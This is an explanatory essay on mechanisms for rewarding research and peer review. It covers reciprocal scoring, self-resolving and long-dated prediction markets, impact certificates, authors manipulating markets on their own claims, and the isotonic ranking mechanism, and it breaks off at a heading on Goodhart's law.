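In reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in 2021 for unanswerable questions, people in each of two groups forecast the other group's median forecast and earn more the closer they come. The method isn't designed to recover the truth, but the hope is that skilled forecasters will expect other skilled forecasters to be roughly right, and so will try to be right themselves.

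This works if the other group has much better information than any one person. Suppose its members pool so much evidence that their median forecast is nearly 1 for sound papers and nearly 0 for unsound ones. A reviewer who thinks a paper is sound with probability 0.8 then expects the median to be about 0.8 on average, and should report 0.8.

It works less well when each of the others knows only as much as the reviewer. In two large groups of honest reviewers who don't share their impressions, the median report is 0.8 for a sound paper and 0.3 for an unsound one. A reviewer with a favourable impression therefore expects a median of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, and does better to report that than 0.8. If everyone reasons this way, the best report falls to 0.65, and eventually to 0.60, the probability everyone assigned before reading.

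If two groups agree beforehand to report 0.9 for every claim, they will predict each other perfectly, and nobody gains by breaking the agreement. Keeping the groups apart makes this harder to arrange, but they could still settle on an obvious number without talking.

### Markets that settle on the last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the person who serves as the reference more information than everyone else. Their market works as follows:

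1. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last k participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, judged by the final one.

If the previous forecast was q₀, the new one is q and the final one is r, the payment is

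r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. Participants do best by reporting what they expect the final forecast to be. If everyone is honest, the final forecaster knows everything a participant knew and more. The participant can't predict which way the extra information will move the forecast, so their best guess of the final forecast is their own current belief.

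Participants can distort the final forecast by lying. Suppose the market opens at 0.60 and the first reviewer has a favourable impression. If the next person has no information and repeats the last forecast, an honest report of 0.80 earns 0.09, while reporting 0.30, as if the impression were unfavourable, earns 0.18. If the next person has an independent impression, the lie earns only 0.05 on average, because the new information tends to move the forecast back up.

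This is why the last k people aren't scored. Srinivasan and colleagues' general formula, which must cover any price the market might reach, requires k to be at least 12 in this example. A journal that wanted 20 scored forecasts on average would need about 32 participants per paper. The proof also assumes that everyone shares a prior and already has independent information. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the effort of acquiring that information, such as the time spent reading a paper, for future work.

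If everyone repeats the opening forecast, all the scored payments are zero because nobody improves on anyone else's forecast. This is an equilibrium, but an unattractive one. Agreeing on a different number can be very profitable. Suppose the market opens at 0.60, the first participant reports 0.01 and everyone else repeats it. The first participant earns 0.86 and can share it with the others, or they can take turns going first over several papers. Honest participants earn at most 0.67 in total on average, even if they work out the truth for every paper. Anyone who reports 0.80 when the others have agreed on 0.01 loses heavily. If the market paid according to the truth, the same plan would lose about 2.1 on average.

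The choice of reference also matters, because scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents participants from coordinating to inflate their payments. If the sponsor instead scored each forecast against the one made, say, 12 places later, in order to pay people sooner, participants could alternate between 0 and 1. Each person would contradict the person before and agree with the person 12 places later, and in theory their payments would be infinite.

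A better defence against agreements among forecasters is to have k trusted people forecast last, an option Srinivasan and colleagues suggest. These people would have to read the paper and not rely on the earlier forecasts, or a coordinated group could mislead them too.

Lehmann objects that an asset whose value depends only on its own final price is a bubble. The Many Labs 2 replications took so long that the organisers of the replication markets paid traders according to final prices. But as Lehmann notes, the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so their accuracy is not evidence of how people behave when they know that their pay depends only on the final price.

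### Settling a market by a random draw

Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, want traders to reveal their evidence as well as their forecasts. In their example, the hypothesis is the first of three equally likely possibilities. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the hypothesis a probability of one half. If they share only these numbers, each may assume the other ran the same experiment. If they share their results, they know the hypothesis is true.

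Everyone in their market gets the same amount of play money and access to a public chat. The market closes once nobody has traded for a set time. Contracts then pay out at random, with a probability equal to the final price. Afterwards, the sponsor can give participants real rewards in proportion to their play money. The organisers invite everyone to trade as if the truth would settle the market, and to post their evidence.

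The argument that people will do so assumes that many traders know only the public evidence. If they all follow the invitation, they hold the price at the probability that the public evidence supports, and one person with limited funds can't keep it anywhere else. Someone with private evidence can profit only by persuading them. Suppose the price is 0.60 and a statistician has an analysis that would convince everyone that the probability is 0.80. She buys contracts at 0.60, posts the analysis and makes an expected profit of 0.20 on each. The analysis is also useful to the journal, unlike a forecast on its own. The argument also assumes that others can check the evidence and that nobody can pass off false evidence as true.

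Osipov and Osipov haven't tested the full system, but they cite a 2009 experiment where traders bet on the order in which three genes activate one another. Prices failed to combine the traders' information in half the cases when each trader's information was private, but closely matched the right probability every time when all of it was public. This supports using the chat, but not the random draw.

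With the same automated dealer, the draw pays the same on average as Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, so agreeing on a price of 0.01 is just as profitable. If b is 100 and each trader starts with 100 tokens, five traders have enough to push the price there from 0.60. The market stays open until trading stops, so honest traders with more money could push the price back, but nobody will if everyone is colluding. Osipov and Osipov reply that universal collusion is unlikely in a large group, that the dealer's losses are limited, and that anyone can compare the final price with the evidence in the chat. A sponsor could refuse to pay if the price were 0.01 and the chat were empty, but colluding traders could post weak arguments, which somebody competent would have to review.

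## Rewards for research whose value appears years later

Sometimes the outcome of research becomes known too late to inform a decision about a grant or a job. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) puts anything like a scientific consensus about eighty years later. Arrhenius died in 1927, so he would not have lived to receive a prize that waited for that consensus.

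### How late recognition comes

Stories like this can mislead, because people tell them only about ideas that won in the end. In 2015 Qing Ke and three colleagues looked more systematically, among more than 22 million papers, for work that other researchers ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and calculated

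delay score = Σ (citations on the line − actual citations) / max(1, actual citations)

over all the years up to the best one. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores about zero. If nobody cites a paper for 20 years and then 40 people cite it in a single year, it scores 380. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores, with no gap between a few neglected classics and everything else. One of the highest scores belonged to a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide, which took off only when researchers became interested in graphene in the 2000s.

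Two years later, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan asked whether unusual work takes longer to be recognized. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in their field over the long run, but not when only the first three years of citations were counted. Citations are a rough measure of value, though, and neither study could detect good ideas that nobody ever picked up.

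### What waiting does to a price

If all payments arrive ten years late, they lose value in the same proportion, so a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty, but the journal has to pay more. At 5% interest, the maximum payment M for the reviewer whose careful reading costs 200 dollars would have to rise from 5,208 to about 8,500 dollars.

A trader is in a different position, because they pay now and collect later. Let b be what one dollar would grow to elsewhere by the time the market settles. In the model of Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, someone who believes the probability is q

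buys if q > price × b
sells if 1 − q > (1 − price) × b

and otherwise stays out. Over ten years at 5%, b is 1.63. A trader who believes 0.90 therefore buys only below 0.55:

| Years until settlement | Most that someone who believes 0.90 will pay | Most that anyone will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The same trader would sell only above 0.94. If an automated dealer opened the market at 0.50, traders who all put the probability at 0.90 would push the price up to 0.55 and stop. If it opened at 0.80, they would leave it there. The price then depends largely on where the dealer started. With 15 years or more to wait, nobody would trade at 0.50, not even someone certain of the answer.

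If stakes earned the same 5%, b would in effect return to 1 and prices could serve as probabilities. Another solution is to give traders tokens that they can't spend elsewhere, as the replication markets did. But a trader who can also bet those tokens on a contract that settles next month still has a reason to avoid the ten-year one.

### The record of long-dated markets

Page and Clemen tested their model on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an online exchange, with more than 500,000 transactions. Events priced at 0.20 happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 0.80 happened 87.4% of the time. Prices were therefore too close to 0.5, as the model predicts, and the bias was worse when more than 100 days remained. Most of the bias came from political markets.

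Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias remained. Page and Clemen suggest that good traders give up more than bank interest when they lock up their money. For example, a trader who makes 2% on each trade can earn over 10% from five short trades in a row.

Later data show a similar pattern. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, by fitting

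ln(true odds) = a + slope × ln(odds implied by the price)

A slope of 1 means that prices are about as extreme as they should be, and a higher slope means that they are too close to 0.5. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month ahead, when a price of 0.70 meant a probability of about 0.75. But the slope at more than a month was 1.73 for politics and 0.96 for entertainment. The interest traders lose by locking up their money can't easily explain that difference, since it is the same per dollar in both categories.

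Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, isolated the effect of interest in a simulation. Each market had ten traders, all run by the language model GPT-5.2. They received equally good information whether the event was four days or two years away, and could put their money into bonds or shares instead. In 400 simulated markets the averages were:

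| Market | Share of wealth in the market at the end | Error in the final price |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 74.9% | 2.0 points |
| Two years, no interest | 16.9% | 2.8 points |
| Two years, with interest | 61.6% | 2.1 points |

When traders had to wait, most of the money left the market, but the price became only slightly less accurate, though the theory had predicted a bias of about six points. If human traders behave the same way, much of the bias on real exchanges must have other causes.

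Long-dated prices can also be useful despite a bias. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, found that markets on American presidential elections were more accurate than polls well before election day. Polls measure current opinion and don't try to forecast, so beating them is a low standard. All of this evidence covers far shorter delays than the ones that matter in research, since the longest market in Page and Clemen's data lasted 649 days.

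### Deadlines and wording

A market that must last for decades also needs its traders, its judges and its exchange to stay around. Intrade itself closed in 2013.

A deadline avoids an endless wait, but traders then bet on whether a statement will be proved in time rather than whether it is true. *Gambling on the Riemann Hypothesis* (2006) describes a contract on whether someone would prove the hypothesis by 2020. A trader who was 95% sure that the hypothesis was true, but saw only a 20% chance of a proof by 2020, should have paid at most 20% of the payout. The proof came in November 2026, so buyers who kept the contract until the deadline would have lost their money even though the hypothesis is true.

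Forecasters seem especially bad at this kind of timing. Some had recently expected the hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving any of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems that year. Both mistakes probably came from underestimating AI. As *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* points out, hundreds of ten-year forecasts can go wrong for the same reason, and nobody can learn from them until the ten years are up.

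The criteria can also become outdated. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge its prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that relied heavily on Claude. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A contract on whether the prize will be awarded would still be open, although mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true.

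*Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* observes that very specific questions protect bettors from disputes over judging, but that sponsors mainly care about the general questions behind them. For example, "Will this paper have 500 citations by 2036?" is easy to settle, but if AI multiplies the number of papers, 500 citations may mean much less in 2036 than they do now.

### Replacing a long wait with short ones

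To avoid waiting ten years to score forecasts, a journal could ask a new group for a forecast every year and score each group against the next group's forecast. Only the last group would be scored against the real outcome. The self-resolving markets described earlier also score forecasts against later ones, but never against an outcome.

If the journal scores each group by the squared difference between its forecast and the next group's, each group does best by reporting the forecast it expects from the next group. As in those markets, this expected forecast matches the group's own belief if the later groups are honest and well informed.

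A later group's mistake can spread to earlier groups. Suppose a paper has a 0.60 chance of proving important, but everyone knows that the year-nine group will be too impressed by its famous authors and say 0.70. The year-eight group then does best by also saying 0.70, even if its members believe the chance is 0.60, and so does every earlier group. Each forecast matches the next one exactly, so only the last group loses reward for the mistake.

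Real checks along the way reduce the problem. If the journal has a probability a of discovering the true outcome each year and scoring that year's forecasts against it, the best report is

a × 0.60 + (1 − a) × next year's forecast

and the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − a with every step back. With a = 0.2, an error of 0.10 in year nine becomes 0.017 in year one. This could work for a claim that someone can test at any time. It can't work for an idea whose importance nobody can check early.

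If people have to buy contracts, interest also lowers the price at each earlier step. A contract worth 0.90 in a year's time is worth 0.86 today. A contract that pays next year's price of 0.86 is worth 0.82, and after ten steps the price is 0.55 again.

The journal could also base payment on an early indicator, such as citations after three years. This would shorten the wait and give traders a clear outcome, but Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's results suggest that the reward would miss much of the value of the most novel papers.

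### Paying afterwards and selling the claim to payment

A retroactive prize needs no forecasts because the sponsor pays only once the value of the research is clear, as the Clay Institute plans to do. Until then, researchers need other funding. The institute announced its prizes in 2000 and, under its two-year rule, can't pay the Riemann hypothesis prize before late 2028. At 5% interest, a million dollars paid then was worth about $255,000 in 2000. Hanson (1993) adds that prizes can cause wasteful races to be first. A prize for the finished proof also needn't reward people whose earlier work made it possible, such as Balaban, who worked on Yang-Mills theory decades before OpenAI's proof.

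Impact certificates are meant to give researchers cash before any retroactive payment arrives. A researcher sells an investor the right to that future payment. If a project has a 10% chance of earning $1 million in ten years, the certificate is worth about $61,000 today at 5% annual interest. An investor who wants a 15% annual return for taking such a risk would pay only about $25,000.

After selling the certificate, the researcher no longer gains if the work turns out well, and before the sale they have a strong incentive to exaggerate the work's value. Keeping part of the certificate would help with both problems. The investor also has to trust that a sponsor will still exist and want to pay in ten years. Another problem is that a certificate can't be worth less than zero, so the certificate for a project equally likely to do great good or great damage would sell at a price that reflects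 only the possible good.

Resellable stakes work similarly. A trader who buys at 0.30 and sells at 0.50 next year, after a good result, doesn't have to wait for settlement. Resale doesn't remove the discount, though, because the next buyer also has to wait.

Klett (2026), in *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, proposes contracts on ideas that never settle. Suppose the idea is that language models can apply what they learn to unfamiliar problems:

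1. A scientist opens a separate market on the result of one experiment, and commits in advance to which result would support the idea.
2. When the result is in, the scientist may trade on it before anyone else knows.
3. The scientist receives the profit as options on the idea contract, which gain value if its price moves in the direction that the experiment supports. The options never expire, and the scientist can use them at any time.
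4. The dealers who supply the options protect themselves by buying or selling the idea contract, which moves its price.

A trader who expects future experiments to support the idea can profit by buying the contract now. Scientists have a reason to be careful, because their options pay well only if later results agree with their own.

Nobody has tested the design. Its experiment markets settle on real results, so traders are betting partly on those results and not only on what other traders will think. But nothing ever forces the price of the idea to match the truth, and scientists who all use the same faulty measure will be rewarded.

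In mathematics, a researcher with a proof can be rewarded without waiting years. Under the scheme in *logical share splitting*, someone who has proved a statement can create shares in it for free and sell them at once, while everyone else has to tie up money to hold them. But the prover has to keep the proof secret for as long as they want to profit from it.

### Science Markets

Science Markets, which opened in November 2026, sets no end date for its markets and settles each one only when three AI models give the same answer. A true statement therefore can't lose just because its proof came late, as it could under the old Riemann contract.

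Timing still affects what a contract is worth if stakes earn no interest. Suppose a market has the same chance h of settling each year, and traders could earn interest i elsewhere. A dollar paid at settlement is then worth, on average,

h / (h + i)

today. If h is 10% and i is 5%, this is 0.67, so someone who believes 0.90 should pay at most 0.60. If h is only 2%, they should pay at most 0.26.

Some questions can also be settled in only one direction. A single discovery would prove that there is life on another planet, but nothing could soon prove that there is none. People who bet against life there might be right and never collect, so they have little reason to correct a price that is too high.

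Requiring all three models to agree makes a hasty settlement less likely. If each model is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three agree on 73% of yes-or-no questions and are almost always right when they do. Models that make the same mistakes would give much less protection. Over ten years, the operators will presumably also replace the models, so traders have to guess how future models will interpret today's question.

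### When the model is gone before the verdict

The delay is harder to deal with when the researcher is an AI research agent, meaning an AI system that carries out research with little human direction. A young scientist can work for a reputation that takes ten years to earn, but by then an agent's developer will probably have replaced its underlying model several times, and a payment can't change the behaviour of a model no longer in use.

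The money can still influence the company that operates the agent. A company that expects retroactive prizes, or that holds certificates in its agents' work, has a reason to choose agents whose work lasts. It will discount those rewards like any other investor, and a start-up short of cash may discount them heavily. Using AI traders doesn't remove this discounting. Maresca's simulated traders, instructed to maximise their final wealth, took most of their money elsewhere when the market paid no interest.

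Late verdicts could also help train a successor model. In 2036, a developer could train a new model using judgments about which research from 2026 turned out to matter. But those judgments would cover old problems and methods, and there would be few of them for the longest delays.

The developer needs a reward within days or weeks to shape the agent while it is still in use. This reward must be a forecast of the work's eventual value, or an early indicator of it. If the forecast favours papers that resemble past successes, training will teach the agent to write such papers. The developer may have replaced the agent several times before anyone finds out that the forecast was wrong.

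## Authors who trade on their own research

Authors usually know more than anyone else about whether their claims will hold up. If they can bet on those claims, they can profit from information they left out of the paper, push up the market price when a high price benefits them in some other way, or interfere with the test. The economics replication markets barred the original authors from trading, which prevented all three but also kept their knowledge out of the prices.

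### Betting on what the paper leaves out

Suppose the market price implies a 0.60 chance that a claim will replicate. The author ran a pilot study that failed, left it out of the paper, and believes the chance is 0.20. With the automated dealer described earlier and b = 100, moving the price to 0.20 earns the author 33 tokens on average. The journal gets a more accurate price because it now reflects the failed pilot, which readers could not have learned about from the paper.

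Trading by authors also hurts the journal, because outsiders have less reason to read a paper if its author is likely to trade first and take the profit. It also gives the author a reason to leave the failed pilot out of the paper, since the author can profit from it only while it stays secret.

### Pushing up a price that brings a grant

In 2005 and 2006, employees of GE Energy traded securities on new technology ideas, and the company funded the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, uses this as an example of a market in which traders may gain more from the funding decision than from their trades.

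Suppose a funder looks at the final price of a claim and gives its author a grant worth 200 tokens for each unit of price, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.80 brings 80 tokens. The price is 0.40, and the author agrees with it. If the author pushes it to 0.80 anyway,

gain if the claim replicates = 100 × ln(0.80/0.40) = 69
loss if it doesn't = 100 × ln(0.60/0.20) = 110
expected loss = 0.6 × 110 − 0.4 × 69 = 38

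The grant more than covers this, and the author ends up 42 tokens ahead on average.

Smaller grants lead to smaller pushes, but the best push is never zero. If the honest price is p and the author moves it by a small amount d, the expected loss is roughly

b × d² / (2p(1 − p))

This loss grows with the square of d, whereas the grant grows in proportion to d, so a small enough push is always profitable. With a grant worth only 20 tokens per unit of price, the author would do best to push the price from 0.40 to 0.45. With the original grant, raising b to 1,000 would also limit the push to 0.05, but the sponsor could then lose ten times as much.

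In practice the tokens may also be worth very little. Replication Markets planned prizes of roughly 60 dollars a round for each active trader. No grants depended on its prices, but if they had, an author could have wasted every point in a round on one claim and given up only about 60 dollars in prizes on average.

### Do other traders push the price back?

The usual reply is that a manipulator loses money to better-informed traders. Once the author has pushed the price to 0.80, anyone who believes the probability is 0.40 can move the price back and expect to earn the same 38 tokens. If that happens before the funder looks at the price, the author has paid 38 tokens without influencing the funder.

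Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested in a laboratory in 2006 whether traders who gain from a higher price can make a market less accurate. Half the participants received a bonus that rose with the market's median price, and everyone knew that some traders had this bonus. According to Chen and colleagues, the manipulators tried to raise prices, but the others accepted trades at lower prices and the market remained as accurate as before.

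In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) model a market where the other traders know how far a manipulator wants to push the price on average. These traders allow for this, so the average push has no effect. They don't know the exact target, however, and this uncertainty creates mispricing that an informed trader can profit from. More people then find it worthwhile to become informed, which can raise average accuracy. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, stresses that the argument concerns what traders expect beforehand. If everyone else's trades are held fixed, a manipulator's purchase does raise the price.

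This protects a funder only if somebody recognises that the price is wrong, has enough money to correct it, and can trade after the author but before the decision. That person must also expect to earn more than the checking costs. If tokens are dollars, 38 dollars won't pay for 200 dollars' worth of careful reading. Correcting a smaller error earns even less. An author who pushes a price from 0.50 to 0.55 gains a grant of 10 tokens, and leaves an expected profit of only half a token for whoever corrects it.

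The best field evidence concerns pushes of this size. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly divided 817 markets on the platform Manifold into three groups. They raised the price by five points in one group, lowered it by five in another, and left the third alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups shrank from 10 points at the start to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The researchers skipped any market that would have cost more than about two dollars to move.

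Most replication markets would probably recover about as slowly. The average market in the experiment had 27 traders, the same number as for a typical claim in the psychology replication markets. Markets with more traders recovered faster, undoing 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. Recovery also seemed faster when another forecasting site, Metaculus, covered the same question (47% compared with 23%), though this difference could be due to chance. Traders who have no other estimate to consult may treat the price as evidence, and a claim from a journal article rarely has a second market.

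Manifold's traders played for a currency they could only give to charity, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars, this time pushing prices by four points. Prices again moved part of the way back, but a gap remained on every day they measured.

These results don't show that an author could hold a price at 0.80 when everyone else believes 0.40. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes would look implausible and fade. In one earlier attempt at a racetrack, a researcher placed large bets and then cancelled them, and no effect remained after about 20 minutes. But Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet in each market, and an author could bet repeatedly. Laboratory results also differ. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents evidence against the view that markets withstand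 manipulation. A funder who reads prices from a market with a few dozen traders should probably expect large, crude pushes to fail and modest ones to succeed.

A funder can at least make last-minute attempts to move the price less useful by smoothing prices over time. Replication Markets did this over the second half of its two-week trading period, according to Gordon. With a simple seven-day average, pushing the price from 0.40 to 0.80 for the final day would raise the average by only 0.06.

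### Changing the result

Authors can influence a replication without faking anything. They can word a claim so vaguely that almost any result supports it, or delay sending their materials until the replicating team gives up. They can also bet against their own paper and then spoil the replication, for example by sending the team an outdated version of the questionnaire.

Suppose the price is 0.60 and the author believes the claim has a 0.90 chance of replicating. Moving the price to 0.90 earns the author 23 tokens on average, while moving it to 0.05 and making the replication fail earns 87. Proper scoring rules have the same weakness. If the chance of replication is p, an honest forecaster paid one minus the Brier score expects 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest when the result is most uncertain. An author who can force a failure can predict it with certainty and collect the full payment.

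Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, work out which proper scoring rules avoid rewarding a forecaster for actions that harm the sponsor. If a test has two possible results and the sponsor prefers success, the condition comes down to

payment after success − payment after failure ≥ 0, for every forecast q

In Savage's construction, a curve G gives an honest forecaster's expected reward when the forecast probability of a successful replication is q. The reward after a success minus the reward after a failure equals the slope G′(q), so the curve must never slope downwards if no forecaster is to gain from a failure. For one minus the Brier score, the difference is 2q − 1, so anyone who forecast less than 0.5 gains from a failure. The sponsor can fix this by adding a bonus of 1 whenever the replication succeeds. The difference becomes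 2q, which is never negative. Honest forecasting remains the best strategy because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast.

Shi and colleagues prove that with n participants, this protection may require the sponsor to pay on the order of n times as much as it otherwise would. In an ordinary market, the sponsor's cost depends only on the opening and closing prices, but with the protection, each person who bets on failure needs a separate bonus. Someone who moves the price from 0.60 to 0.30 gains 56 tokens if the replication fails and loses 69 if it succeeds, so removing the incentive to spoil the replication takes a bonus of at least 125 tokens for success.

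A journal also needs the replication to be a fair test, and a bonus for success gives authors a reason to steer the replication team towards a false positive. To remove every reason to interfere, the journal would have to pay the same amount whatever the result, and then it couldn't reward accurate forecasts. It would do better to protect the test, for example by collecting the authors' materials and fixing the criterion for success before trading opens. It also helps to keep secret which claims will be tested. Gordon reports that even the team running Replication Markets was not to know in advance which of the 3,000 claims would be tested, so a trader who wanted to spoil a replication would have had trouble identifying a target.

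Delays need a different remedy. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies workers who help forecast when they will finish a task and can then work slowly to match the forecast. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to need 10 or 20 weeks to prepare its data for sharing, and loses points equal to the squared error of its forecast. If it honestly forecasts 15 weeks and delivers when the data are ready, it loses 25 points. If it forecasts 20 weeks and always waits until then, it loses nothing. If the journal also deducts 20 points for each week that passes, the laboratory does best to forecast 15 weeks and deliver as soon as it can. The deduction doesn't depend on the forecast, so 15 weeks is still the best forecast.

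Authors also choose which claims to make. If a journal pays them one minus the Brier score for forecasts about their own projects, an honest forecast earns 0.75 on average for a project with an even chance of success and 1 for a project that is certain to fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer show more generally, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, that rewarding an expert for predicting details of the outcome leads them to recommend predictable projects over valuable ones. The scoring rules that avoid this amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project and never letting them bet against it.

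### Exclusion, limits and disclosure

Applied to authors, this rule would let them buy contracts on the success of their own claims but not on their failure. It would remove the profit from sabotage, but it wouldn't stop an author from trying to push the price up, and it would keep bad news, such as the failed pilot, out of the market. Other traders could still learn something from an author who buys nothing, if they expect confident authors to buy.

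A limit on stakes restrains both good and bad trades. If authors can risk only 20 tokens, the one who wants a grant can raise the price from 0.40 to only 0.51. But the author with the failed pilot can lower it from 0.60 to only 0.49, even though the right price is 0.20. Authors can also get around a limit by opening a second account or using a friend's.

Disclosure is more promising in theory. Chen and colleagues analyse a market in which everyone knows that one trader gains from a high final price. Suppose the author's evidence is either good, which implies a 0.70 chance of replication, or poor, which implies 0.40. With the original grant, convincing the others that the evidence is good is worth 0.30 × 200 = 60 tokens. Pushing the price to 0.87 costs 61 tokens more than honest trading if the evidence is poor, but only 10 tokens more if it is good. Only an author with good evidence would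 do it, so the next trader can infer that the evidence is good and move the price to 0.70. The funder gets the right price, at a cost to the author of 10 tokens.

Other traders can infer what the author knows from the price only if they know how much the author stands to gain. A trader who sees a price of 0.87 can't draw the same conclusion if the grant might be worth 1,000 tokens per unit of price. Chen and colleagues prove that if traders aren't sure whether the author has an outside interest, and that interest is large enough, no equilibrium reveals everything the author knows. Even if the interest is fully disclosed, there are other equilibria in which the author pushes the price to the same level whatever the evidence.

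Disclosure may also make funders too suspicious. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers in an experiment relied too little on market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation worsened their decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

If a market price affects an author's funding, excluding the author from trading seems the safest default. The funder could still ask the author for a forecast and read it separately, knowing who made it. Most authors have an interest in praising all their work, so the forecast may be uninformative, though they might be more candid about which of their papers is best.

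### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposed a way to use such comparisons, called the isotonic mechanism. An author who submits several papers to a conference ranks them from best to worst. The conference then replaces the review scores y with adjusted scores r that minimise

Σ (y − r)²

while following the author's ranking. If the scores already agree with the ranking, they stay the same. If a lower-ranked paper scored higher than the one above it, the conference gives both papers their average.

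Suppose paper A deserves a 7 and paper B a 5, and reviewers score each paper two points too high or two points too low, with equal probability. The four possible results are equally likely:

| Review scores (A, B) | Adjusted scores if the author ranks A first | Adjusted scores if the author ranks B first |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |
| 9, 3 | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |
| 5, 7 | 6, 6 | 5, 7 |
| 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

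With the honest ranking, the total squared error for the two papers falls from 8 to 6.5 on average.

The author's honesty depends on what they want from the scores. A false ranking tends to bring the two scores closer together than an honest one does. Su's proof assumes that the author's benefit from a score is convex, so each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. That assumption fits an author who hopes for an award. If only points above 6 are worth anything, the author gains an average of 1.75 points by ranking honestly and 1.25 by ranking falsely.

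An author who only wants papers accepted may prefer the false ranking. If the conference accepts every paper with a score of 4 or more, the honest ranking gets 1.5 papers accepted on average, while the false one always gets both accepted. The proof also assumes that the author values all their papers in the same way. An author whose student needs paper B for a job application would rank B first, which raises its average score from 4.75 to 6.25.

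The mechanism's main trial took place at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 6,538 submissions from 18,515 authors. Only the 4,505 authors with two or more submissions could rank their papers, and *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) reports that 1,331 of them did. For authors with more than three submissions, adjusting the scores reduced the estimated error by nearly 20% or more.

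A paper's true score is unknown, so the researchers measured error against a stand-in. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) notes that these measures overstate the real error. If they do so by the same amount before and after the adjustment, the real percentage improvement is larger than the estimate. A more serious limitation is that the rankings didn't affect which papers the conference accepted. The trial is good evidence that authors know something about their papers that reviewers miss, but it doesn't show whether authors would rank honestly if acceptance depended on their rankings. The authors who volunteered may also have been unusually candid.

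Most papers have several authors, who may disagree. One method goes through the authors one at a time, adjusting the scores of each author's papers and setting those papers aside, until every paper has one adjusted score. Another uses several authors' rankings for the same paper and averages the resulting scores. *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership* (2023) tests the approach on data from the machine learning conferences ICML and ICLR. A paper keeps its original score if none of its authors has a second paper to compare it with.

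Authors can also exploit the mechanism by submitting papers they don't care about. The adjustment never lowers the score of the paper an author ranks first, and raises it whenever the paper ranked directly below scores higher. If an author ranks a serious paper above a throwaway one, and the serious paper scores 5 while the throwaway gets a 7 by chance, both end up with 6. Su acknowledges this problem and adds that, under the mechanism, careless reviews of one paper can affect the author's other papers. He suggests that organisers first try the mechanism on a random group of authors and require everyone in the group to rank their papers.

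## Rewarding predicted replicability instead of importance

Even if authors are honest and forecasts are accurate, a funder that rewards the work most likely to replicate can end up with the wrong research. Suppose it must choose between two projects:

| | Chance that the main claim replicates | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Bold project | 0.25 | 20 | 5 |

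A funder is choosing between a safe project with a 95% chance of replicating and a bold one with a 25% chance. The safe project is worth 1 if it replicates, the bold one is worth 20, and either is worth nothing if it fails. A funder that chooses by predicted replicability picks the safe project, although the bold one is worth more than five times as much on average. The bold project is the better choice unless its chance of replicating is below 0.95/20, or just under 5%. A hundred safe projects would be worth 95 in total on average, and a hundred bold ones 500, but a public that judged the funder by its replication rate would rate the safe choice much higher.

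### Goodhart's law

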